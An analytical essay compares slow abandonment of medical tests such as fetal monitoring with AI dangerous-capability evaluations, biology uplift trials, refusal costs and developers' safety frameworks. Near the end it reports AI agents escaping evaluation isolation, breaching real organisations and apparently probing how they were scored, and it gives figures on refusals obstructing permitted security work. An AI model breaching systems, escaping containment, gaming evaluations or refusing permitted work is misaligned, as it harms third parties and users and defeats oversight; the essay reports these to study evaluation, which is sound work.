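Wiener and Welch reported in 2007 that American use of the pulmonary artery catheter had fallen steeply after 1996. In that year, several years before the large randomised trials, Connors and colleagues linked the catheter to a higher risk of death. If the Connors study caused the decline, doctors began to abandon the catheter because of a harm that it probably mostly did not cause. The trials later supported the decision for a different reason, because they found no benefit.

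PSA testing in the United States fell after the Preventive Services Task Force recommended against it in 2012, then partly recovered. The Task Force softened its advice as the European trial's results improved, so the recovery was not simply a failure to follow the evidence. Japan's neuroblastoma screening programme ended much more abruptly, within a year of the health ministry asking a committee to reconsider it.

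Fetal monitoring spread before anyone had good evidence about it and kept spreading after the evidence arrived. UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, dates the first commercial monitor in the United States to 1968 and reports that within ten years half of California deliveries involved one. The New Republic's *Most Common Childbirth Practice in U.S. Is Unnecessary & Dangerous* gives a national figure of 45% for 1980. Coughlin and Huntzinger's *ACOG Recommendations for Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2005) reports that use rose to 62% in 1988, 74% in 1992 and 85% in 2002. The latest guideline from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG), *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), puts it at nearly 90%.

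Official advice against routine monitoring has not ended it elsewhere. Canada's obstetric society recommends listening to the fetal heartbeat at intervals for healthy women. But Patey, Curran and colleagues (2017), in *Intermittent auscultation versus continuous fetal monitoring*, report that 75% of Canadian women had continuous monitoring, most of them at low risk.

### Inside one labour ward

De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues (2025), in *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice*, studied why monitoring persists by watching staff at a large American teaching hospital with about 4,500 births a year. They had already asked doctors, nurses and midwives for their reasons in focus groups, but people don't always do what they say they do, so three of the researchers spent 121 hours on the ward between October 2018 and July 2019, following staff and sitting with them at the nurses' stations. They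 also interviewed six senior or well-placed people, including the director of nursing and three specialist doctors.

The ward's policy supported listening to the fetal heartbeat at intervals for low-risk women. Most of these women had continuous monitoring anyway, and those who didn't were mainly patients of the nurse-midwives.

Staff knew about the trials, but many still thought monitoring was safer. One obstetrician had cared for a mother whose baby died after staff had listened to the heartbeat at intervals. She argued that a mother can recover from an unwanted caesarean but never fully from the death of her baby, so even a very rare benefit would be worth many operations. This is a serious argument, and the trials were too small to rule out a modest reduction in deaths. But they also haven't shown that monitoring would have saved such a baby, as she assumed. A caesarean also makes later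 pregnancies more dangerous, so some of its harm comes years afterwards, when nobody connects it with the monitor.

The category of low-risk women was also shrinking. A nurse-midwife told the researchers that staff kept adding conditions to the high-risk list, to the point where few of their patients might qualify for listening.

#### Training

Few of the doctors had learned to manage a labour without a monitor. One obstetrician recalled that the director of maternal–fetal medicine, which deals with high-risk pregnancies, told the trainee obstetricians that monitoring had minimal benefits. He challenged one of them to manage a labour without it but predicted that none of them would, and nobody taught them how. A medical student who had spent five weeks on the ward did not know what intermittent listening was.

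Another student explained that new doctors are unsure of themselves and want all the information they can get, so they come to depend on the monitor's trace early and find it hard to give up. Residents also had little training in reading it. They took one four-hour course, while nurses took two courses and then worked alongside an experienced colleague for three months.

#### Staffing and trust

Listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals takes more of a nurse's time than continuous monitoring. If she listens every 15 minutes, an eight-hour first stage of labour means 32 bedside checks. With continuous monitoring, she can watch several women's traces on a screen at the nurses' station, ask a colleague to watch them while she eats, and scroll back later to fill in her notes. An obstetrician worried that this convenience left women with less company and support.

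The trace also lets doctors check a baby's condition without relying on a nurse's report. Almost 40 doctors on the ward took turns covering low-risk labours, and they worked with about 200 nurses. That makes about 8,000 possible pairs, nearly twice the number of births in a year, so many pairs would rarely have worked together. A doctor who doesn't know the nurse may prefer to see the heartbeat on a screen.

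The shortage of staff to listen to the fetal heartbeat is an old complaint. In *Why Are We Using Electronic Fetal Monitoring?*, Kripke suggested in 1999 that hospitals could hire trained birth attendants to do it. The 12 Ontario nurses whom Patey and colleagues interviewed also blamed competing tasks and lack of time. Eleven were confident that they could listen properly, so lack of skill was not the main obstacle for them.

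#### Equipment and routine

Some hospital rules made continuous monitoring more likely even though they had little to do with the choice of monitor. The ward required every woman to have about 20 minutes on the monitor before admission. Once she was attached, it was easier to leave her on it than to persuade everyone that the trace was normal enough to stop. Women who can't move around often need more pain relief, and the usual choice, an epidural, requires continuous monitoring.

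The most useful finding came from a change to the hospital's electronic records system, which had automatically ordered continuous monitoring when a woman arrived unless someone changed the order. A committee of doctors, nurses and midwives made intermittent listening the default and required staff to select a risk factor before ordering continuous monitoring. This did not require persuading anyone about the trial evidence. More of the eligible women then had intermittent listening, and De Vries and colleagues cite similar results from other hospitals.

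#### Patients' wishes

Women rarely asked for either method, and staff rarely offered them a choice. In earlier research by the same team, 28 new mothers were surprised to learn that continuous monitoring had any risks. In a separate survey, more than 80% of women thought staff should ask for consent before using it. To show how little choice women may have, Dakkak and colleagues describe an imaginary patient with a healthy pregnancy, two previous uncomplicated births and a normal trace on arrival. Staff put her on the monitor anyway, and she has to ask whether she can take it off to have a shower.

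The study covered one ward, which can't represent all American hospitals. Three of the five researchers were nurse-midwives, whose profession tends to favour listening, and the team did not interview patients. The study is good at showing how different pressures reinforce each other, but it can't measure how much each one matters.

### Do lawsuits explain it?

Fear of lawsuits is the most common explanation for continuous fetal monitoring. In *Professionals' views of fetal monitoring during labour*, Smith, Begley and colleagues (2012) reviewed 11 studies of 1,194 staff, mostly midwives in the UK. Many valued the paper trace as proof that the baby had been well in their care. Intermittent listening leaves a midwife with only her notes, and midwives worried that in a dispute it would be their word against the parents'.

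Doctors can face legal risk if they follow the evidence when their colleagues do not. In earlier research, De Vries and colleagues found that when evidence conflicts with common practice, American courts usually side with common practice. Doctors who cite their professional association's guidelines in their defense often lose. If nine in ten women have continuous fetal monitoring during labor, a court will probably treat that as normal care, and a doctor who listens to the baby's heartbeat at intervals instead is departing from it. Doctors might all be safer if they changed together, but none of them wants to go first.

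Yet a trace is a poor defence in court. Scientific American's *Ob-Gyns Do Too Much Fetal Monitoring* argues that it is as likely to hurt a doctor as to help. LSU Law Center's *Fetal Monitors* explains that irregularities that meant little during labour look very important once everyone knows the baby was injured. An obstetrician in the ward study described an experiment in which experts judged the same traces twice, six months apart. The second time, the researchers changed the stated outcome to a bad one, and experts who had approved of the care criticised it. Lent argued in a law journal that listening would protect doctors better than the monitor does.

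Several obstetricians on the ward also denied that lawsuits were their main reason for monitoring. Doctors may not admit to defensive medicine, so the denials are weak evidence, but they fit what the researchers saw. The monitor saved staff work every day, whereas most labours never lead to a lawsuit. Fear of lawsuits may have been weaker there than elsewhere, because a teaching hospital's lawyers give its doctors more protection than private practitioners have.

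Staff belief in monitoring does not fully explain why it persists either. In one survey reviewed by Smith and colleagues, 80% of 446 midwives in Northern Ireland disagreed that a safe birth requires a trace, and 74% thought colleagues often used the monitor unnecessarily. Telling these midwives about the trials would have done little, since most of them already agreed with the findings.

### "The worst test in medicine"

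In a New York Times investigation published on 6 November 2025, Sarah Kliff blamed continuous fetal monitoring for America's high caesarean rate. The headline called monitoring the "worst test in medicine", a phrase that Caesar (2025), in *The 'worst test in medicine'?*, attributes to the obstetrician Emmet Hirsch. According to *Investigating the high rates of C-sections*, WHYY's radio interview with Kliff, her explanation is that hospitals keep using the monitors because they fear lawsuits and because the monitors are good for business and save staff time.

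The headline somewhat overstates the case against monitoring, which does reduce newborn seizures. It may also attribute too many caesareans to the monitor. ACOG attributes 27.3% of first caesareans to worrying traces, a large share but still a minority. Ledbetter writes in a nurse's newsletter, *The Problem With Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring*, that unplanned caesareans, including those for suspected fetal distress, tend to happen at times of day that suit the staff. If so, the trace is sometimes the justification for an operation rather than its cause, and removing the monitor would prevent fewer caesareans than the trials suggest.

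Few of the obstetricians who responded defended current practice. Jennifer Lincoln said that doctors are stuck with monitoring because lawyers rely on it heavily, and Steven Clark said that his specialty may be the only one still doing major surgery without any evidence of benefit. Others want better monitoring rather than less of it. Frasch and colleagues agree that false alarms drive up caesareans but blame doctors' habit of reading heart-rate patterns in isolation. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New Fetal Monitoring Tool Could Reduce Unnecessary C-Sections* (2026), the obstetrician Ernie Graham calls the current system deeply flawed, and his team is developing a replacement.

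ACOG had published its new guideline a month before the investigation. It allows intermittent listening for low-risk women who are not receiving oxytocin, if the woman and her doctor agree and the hospital has enough nurses, but it does not recommend listening over monitoring. ACOG strongly recommends against three additions to the monitor: routine ST analysis, measuring the baby's blood oxygen with a sensor during labour, and relying primarily on computers to interpret the trace. The trials of these additions had also found little or no benefit. Doctors probably find it easier to reject a device that most wards have never depended on.

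Some critics of monitoring have a professional interest in the dispute. Thomas Sartwelle, who co-wrote *Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring during Labor*, worked at a Houston law firm and argues against the lawsuits that blame doctors for cerebral palsy. He also co-wrote the 2016 article by Nelson and colleagues on monitoring and caesareans. The doctors whom parents sue would benefit if judges refused to accept fetal traces as evidence. On the other side, the child neurologist whom Sartwelle's article attacks for defending monitoring had disclosed that he was a paid witness in such cases. The trial results don't depend on either man, but these interests are a reason for caution about how both describe the evidence.

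### What made abandonment easier or harder

Doctors gave up tests most readily when stopping was simple and one person or body could decide to do it:

| Test | Who could stop it | What stopping required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine test for neuroblastoma (Japan) | The national government | Ending one programme | Ended within a year of the review |
| Pulmonary artery catheter (US) | The doctor treating each patient | Not inserting a tube | Use fell steeply |
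| PSA (US) | Each doctor and patient | Not ordering a blood test | Use fell, then partly recovered |
| Continuous fetal monitoring (US) | The whole ward | More nursing time at the bedside | Use rose to nearly 90% |

A doctor who stops using the catheter avoids a fiddly and sometimes dangerous procedure, but a ward that stops continuous monitoring has to find more nurses, retrain its doctors and rewrite its admission rules. The kind of harm may also affect how readily doctors abandon a test. The 1996 study suggested that the catheter was killing patients, whereas the harm from fetal monitoring is an operation that often ends with a healthy baby and grateful parents. A mother who has an unnecessary caesarean will probably believe that monitoring saved her baby's life, just as a patient with an overdiagnosed cancer will probably believe that screening saved their own.

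This comparison is weak evidence. It covers only four tests, which differ in many ways, and it is easy to invent an explanation after the outcome is known. Use of the catheter might have declined mainly because doctors had newer ways of measuring blood flow, and we can't observe what would have happened without the Connors study. The change to the default order is better evidence because it altered one thing while most other conditions on the ward stayed the same. Even there, an existing trend could look like an effect of the change in a before-and-after comparison.

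### The risk of stopping too soon

Slow abandonment can be an advantage if the evidence against a practice turns out to be wrong. De Vries and colleagues mention breech babies, who lie bottom or feet first. In 2000 Hannah and colleagues published a trial in which planned caesareans had better outcomes than planned vaginal births for these babies. Vaginal breech births then almost disappeared. Other researchers have since challenged the trial, but hospitals can't easily go back because doctors are losing the skill to manage these births.

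The breech trial also suggests that doctors accept evidence for more intervention more readily than evidence for less. Its results supported doing more caesareans, which fitted doctors' training and their fear of lawsuits, and they changed their practice quickly. The trials of fetal monitoring supported less intervention, yet use of the monitor increased.

The International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics argued in 2015 that the monitoring trials were too small to detect differences in major outcomes and too old to apply to current care, and concluded that most experts favour continuing to monitor. The criticism of the trials' size is correct, but Sartwelle and his co-author fairly reply that weak trials are not evidence that monitoring works. An expert who dismisses the trials as too old also cannot cite the reduction in seizures they found, which is the best evidence for monitoring.

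Defenders can also point to a newer observational study, cited by ACOG, in which Chen and colleagues examined 1,732,211 single births in the United States. Babies monitored during labour were less likely to die soon after birth. But a study this large can still be biased. When hospitals monitor nearly everyone, the women they don't monitor are unusual, and some may have arrived too late for anyone to attach a monitor or do much else to help.

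A new randomised trial would be the best way to settle the matter, but a fair one becomes harder to run with every year of near-universal monitoring. Researchers would need tens of thousands of women. They would also need enough staff who still know how to listen, since otherwise the trial would compare monitoring with listening done badly.

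## AI evaluations: does a positive result mean real harm?

Researchers can find out whether a medical test prevents deaths if they follow enough patients for enough years. They can't check most evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities this way, because the harms that worry developers most, such as an epidemic started with an AI system's help, are very rare or have never happened. Evaluators instead measure what a system can do and infer the danger from that. A capability score is therefore a surrogate outcome, like cancer stage in a screening trial, and is useful only if it predicts harm.

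Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about fixing failed experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest AI systems scored 55% to 61% working alone. But answering questions is only an early step toward causing an outbreak. Someone would also have to want to do harm, get correct advice from the system, follow it successfully in a laboratory and release something that spreads.

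### Beginners at a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 measured uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI system than with the tools they already have. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or computer tasks with known answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory, on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

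| | Computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Design | 10 people alternated between AI and internet only; 47 were randomly assigned to one or the other | All randomly assigned; assessors did not know who had AI |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Main outcome | Accuracy | Completing all three core tasks |
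| Result with AI | Just over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Result with internet only | About 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Ratio (95% confidence interval) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Zhang and colleagues say beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, which is only about three and a half times as high. Both studies used much the same AI systems, from mid-2025, so differences between the systems can't explain why one found a large benefit and the other found none.

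The computer study is good evidence that AI helps beginners answer hard biology questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. With AI, they also beat the experts, who scored 22.2% but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The evidence is limited, though, because only ten people did the question-and-answer benchmarks and some participants had tested AI systems before.

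People with AI did no better on one of the eight benchmarks, scoring 53.4% compared with 58.2% for people without it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on, and they think this removed most of the advantage. If so, much of AI's help may lie in finding the right information. (They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes this result less reliable.)

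AI systems working alone often outscored the people using them. On one molecular biology test, the systems alone scored 49.2%, while people using them scored 25.3%. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, concludes that "model capability alone does not determine risk". Evidently, the user can limit the result even when the task needs no laboratory.

Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, but no technical instruction. The AI systems had their safety filters switched off. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added a statistical model that combined the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI probably helped a little,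 but the results are also consistent with no help or with more than double the chance of success.

The main result is just as uncertain. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At the upper end of the confidence interval, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means a fivefold increase, but the result doesn't rule out a doubling.

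### From laboratory skill to an outbreak

Even a clear laboratory result would be a surrogate for harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to estimate the link from laboratory results to harm by surveying 77 people: 30 superforecasters (who have a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

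Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result, and 30 of the 65 who answered both surveys did not change their estimate. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%.

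The forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of an outbreak. Their estimates are opinions, and most of them had just misjudged the trial. But the estimates suggest that informed people see laboratory success as a relevant warning and still expect other obstacles to prevent most of the harm.

### Overdiagnosis or a false positive?

An AI evaluation resembles the overdiagnosis of cancer when it correctly finds a capability that would not lead to harm. People who want to misuse the system might lack a skill or material it can't supply, or the developer might restrict who can use it. The same help might be available from a textbook or another AI system. In that case the capability could contribute to harm, but withholding this one system would not prevent it.

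In a false positive, the score overstates what the system can do. For example, the system's training data might have included the answers to a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that a few of their participants had come across questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online. A person or program that copies an answer can score well without being able to solve the problem.

The laboratory trial could be an example of overdiagnosis or of false positives. If the AI systems gave good advice but the beginners lacked the skill to follow it, the high benchmark scores were a kind of overdiagnosis. If the advice was bad, the scores were partly false positives, and a better system might fix that within months.

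Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's notebooks and chat records for one task and found evidence of bad advice. The task began with a planning step that needed only a computer. By the trial's original count, 56 people got that step right, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 people had a workable plan. Twelve people completed the task, so as many as 41% of those who could have succeeded did. Manual skill had looked like the main obstacle when the 12 were compared with the original 56.

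If all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The true rate for hands-on work may be lower than 41%, because people who planned badly might also have made mistakes at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues report that AI systems from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Lack of manual skill was still a serious obstacle, since more than half of the people with a workable plan failed.

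*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience protects us less than many people assume. The trial partly supports this argument. 55% of the beginners without AI succeeded at one basic task that experts had expected to be difficult, but fewer than 7% of those beginners completed a whole sequence of tasks.

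A harmless AI capability can also become dangerous when its circumstances change. Some developers of specialised biology software publish only part of their methods, partly to prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a new British government evaluation of whether AI agents can reconstruct such software from what is public. If they can, withholding part of the methods will offer less protection than it does today. A doctor can wait to see whether a tumour grows before the patient dies of something else, but an AI capability has no such end point. Calling a capability "overdiagnosed" can therefore only mean that it is harmless under present conditions.

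### GPT-2: a needless alarm or a sensible precaution?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually convincing text. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* explained that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version because people might use the full one to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

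Critics can reasonably call this overdiagnosis. GPT-2 could do what OpenAI said it could, but writing the text is rarely the hard part of a disinformation campaign, and people could already produce it cheaply. Two computer science graduates had built a similar model by August, so OpenAI could not have kept the capability from the public for long.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that nobody knew in February how people would use the model, and that a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. A nine-month delay was a fairly small sacrifice for time to find out. The lack of known misuse by November is also weak evidence that the full model was harmless, because only the smaller versions were public for most of that period, and machine-written text is hard to identify.

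Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released all of GPT-2 at once. The critics are probably right that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, but that doesn't make the delay a mistake, because a precaution can be worth taking even if the harm never happens.

### What harmless positives cost

Safeguards can obstruct people who have good reasons for asking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, about half of them with AI. The AI refused to answer half of its users at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. About one in five AI users therefore lost time to repeated refusals, although all of them had permission to do the work. The challenges were simulated attacks, so we can't infer from these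 figures how often safeguards obstruct an ordinary programmer or biologist.

Zhang and colleagues found that safeguards obstructed people much less in biology, where 89.6% of those with AI showed no sign of difficulty with them. This helps legitimate researchers, but it also means the safeguards would have done little to stop anyone else.

Most refusals will affect innocent people if misuse is rare, for the same reason that most positive tests for a rare cancer are wrong. Suppose an AI system has a million users, 10 of whom want to cause an epidemic, and a filter blocks 90% of those 10 and 1% of everyone else. It would block 9 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones. The filter could still be worthwhile if a refusal delays a biologist by ten minutes, but probably not if it delays a vaccine project by six months.

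Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined person who is refused will know to look elsewhere. False alarms would then do far more harm. A biologist flagged by mistake can ask a colleague after a refusal, but may waste weeks on a convincing wrong answer or make an experiment unsafe by relying on it.

Developers and researchers also have limited time. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published the reflections of a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial. He estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that developers' filters for biological and similar dangers probably took teams of engineers months to build. He also thinks it is essential to study whether AI helps teams of experts, and expects those studies to be much harder to run. The more time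 the few people with the right skills spend on beginners, the less they have for experts, who may be the more dangerous group, though this loss is hard to quantify.

### Why one negative trial is weak reassurance

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and developers released four new leading AI systems while it was running, so it can't show that the systems of late 2026 are harmless. As of early November 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 systems. Anthropic ran a written exercise with its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists with PhDs produced better plans with the model than with the internet alone, though assessors considered none of the plans fully workable.

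The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had already published some contrary evidence in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Transformer covered in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus as they were with only the internet. The institute also reported that beginners "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have AI. Writing a procedure is still an early step, though, and we can't tell from the second finding how many beginners would have succeeded anyway. In Hong and colleagues' trial, five people completed all the core tasks without AI.

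Trials could also underestimate the danger. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the system to assess, though more practised users might have. But the trial could overestimate the danger too, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. According to the METR post, nobody yet knows which error is larger.

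One reason to act early is that safeguards take time to build. A developer who learns of a dangerous capability six months before anyone can exploit it can use that time to build and test a filter. The METR post therefore recommends preparing safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

The stakes also lower the probability of harm at which action is justified. On the forecasters' figures, a fivefold uplift would raise the chance of a major outbreak in a single year by about 0.4 percentage points. If the outbreak killed 100,000 people, that would be 400 expected deaths. If the forecasts are roughly right, a safeguard that actually prevented even a tenth of those deaths would justify a great deal of inconvenience to researchers.

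Regular trials would reduce the guesswork. The METR post proposes running one about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do, with quicker tests for each new system in between. This is sensible for systems that stay on a developer's own computers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a problem. It would not protect anyone from a system people had already downloaded, and six months may be too long to wait if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

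### Cyberattacks as a counter-example

AI systems that scored high on cyber evaluations turned out to be able to do damage outside the test. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that AI systems were improving at its cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend. Two months later, during an OpenAI evaluation of their cyber skills, AI agents (systems that carry out long series of actions by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

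METR investigated the attack and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that its systems had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April.

The trial by Aguirre and colleagues ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and covered three complete attacks, each made up of several steps. AI made no statistically clear difference to most of the completion rates, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience.

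The results differ partly because the trial used AI systems from 2025, and partly because it measured how much AI helps a person, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face did the work themselves. When a system can carry out every step alone, people's lack of skill doesn't prevent harm. In biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work, so the same scores may indicate less danger there for now.

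We can't use the breaches to estimate how much harm to expect from a given score, because they happened during exercises meant to draw out attacking skills and depended on containment failures by the companies running the tests. The evaluation itself caused some of the harm, as a biopsy can cause an infection. But the organisations breached and their defences were real, so it is no longer plausible that these systems are good only at artificial exercises.

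## AI evaluations: does a result lead to a better decision?

An evaluation that correctly finds a dangerous capability prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. The result has to reach a person with the authority to change the developer's plans, and it has to cross the threshold at which that person will act. They then have to add a safeguard or delay the release, and this response has to prevent harm that would otherwise have happened. Medical screening depends on the same steps, with a treatment in place of a safeguard. Most of the evidence about AI concerns whether a result changes a decision, and very little concerns whether the decision then prevents harm.

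### What developers promise to do

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%.

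Some of the criteria concern what happens after a result:

| Criterion | Scores of the 12 companies |
|---|---|
| There is a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | 10 scored at least 50% |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities are numerical | 8 scored 10% or less |
| The company will stop if its safeguards are inadequate | 4 scored 50%, the rest 25% or less |
| There is proof that safeguards against misuse are strong enough | None scored above 25% |
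| Internal auditors check the process | 7 scored zero |

Most companies have a procedure for deciding how to respond to an evaluation result, but leave themselves a lot of freedom about what to decide. Several promise to act if a model gives "meaningful uplift" but don't define how much uplift is meaningful. Senior executives made the decision at OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI's board could reverse it. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a capability already available elsewhere might not count.

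A company can also change a threshold after a model has crossed it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left them out. xAI may have had a good reason, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards unless it explains the change.

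Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote, so a company with a vague framework might still act cautiously. Their employer, SaferAI, also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

Some discretion is sensible. A doctor who had to operate after every positive test would do more harm than one who could consider the patient first, and a rule about AI may be out of date within a year. But if a developer hasn't said what would make it stop, nobody outside can tell whether it went ahead because of good judgement or commercial pressure. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. The fines make clear promises more valuable to the public, but also give companies a reason to make fewer of them.

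### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained a fairly clear promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy on 24 February 2026 that dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with a procedure for outside review. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

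The main argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones can carry on, and the world may be no safer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky adds that earlier versions always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. The previous version did allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, but Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

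Stelling and colleagues also mention the argument that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. If a positive result would automatically halt a company's most valuable project, the staff who interpret it have a strong reason to call it negative.

The most serious objection is that a promise to pause matters most in a close race, when a company is most tempted to ignore a bad result. If two developers each promise to pause only when they are well ahead, and they are level, both could find a dangerous capability and neither would pause. Stelling and colleagues cite researchers who fear that such conditions will lower standards across the industry.

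The new policy weakens the link between a result and a pause, even if Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway. Breaking a public promise is embarrassing, and the new policy removes much of that embarrassment. Karnofsky is right that the old promise was never binding, since Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it liked. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

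### Frequent findings and infrequent repairs

A framework can't show what a company does with its evaluation results day to day. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied the records of micro1, a recruitment firm whose AI agent interviews job applicants by video. The firm was testing for ordinary faults, not catastrophic dangers, but it also had to act on what it found.

Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews for problems such as interruptions, delays and frozen video. They received a new batch roughly every two weeks. In those five months, the firm made only three updates, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July, to the agent that real applicants spoke to.

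After the April update, interviews were better structured, but the estimated rate of serious failures rose from 2.8% at the end of March to 6.3% in early May. The next update was still more than two months away. Zhang and Esposito think the firm probably lacked the capacity to make repairs more than it lacked information about what to repair. They accept that the records would look the same if the firm preferred to combine many changes into a few updates.

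One paper uses a mathematical model to argue that an evaluation has value only through the repairs that depend on it. In one example, an agent has exactly one of two possible faults, and the firm can't tell which without an evaluation. The fault will cost the firm 10 units, and each repair costs 1 unit.

| Repairs the firm can make | Expected gain without evaluation | Gain with evaluation | Value of the evaluation |
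|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

A firm that can make only one repair benefits most from the evaluation, because it shows which fault to fix. A firm that can make two could fix both faults without the evaluation, so it saves only the cost of an unnecessary repair. If the firm can't repair anything, the evaluation is worthless, as a medical test is when no result would change the treatment. These results come from the model. Zhang and Esposito did not have the data to estimate the value of micro1's own programme.

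The records contain little sign that findings prompted repairs. Of 27 groups of code changes, 63% came within a week of reviewers signing off a batch, compared with 67% expected by chance. This comparison would have detected a real link only about 37% of the time, but the change log also contains no reference to an evaluation finding.

In the most promising case, the firm was testing a version before release. One reviewer's average rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, although scores on the technical checklist barely changed. The fault never reached real applicants. The evaluation may have prevented a bad update, but nobody recorded whether it did, or whether the engineers found the problem through their own tests.

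The agent improved. By September, complaints about interviews had been falling by about 10% a month relative to complaints about other technical problems. But it is hard to credit the evaluation programme for this, because the largest single improvement in the scores came in late May, when the firm had logged no update, and because the firm evaluated the agent throughout, which left no comparison group.

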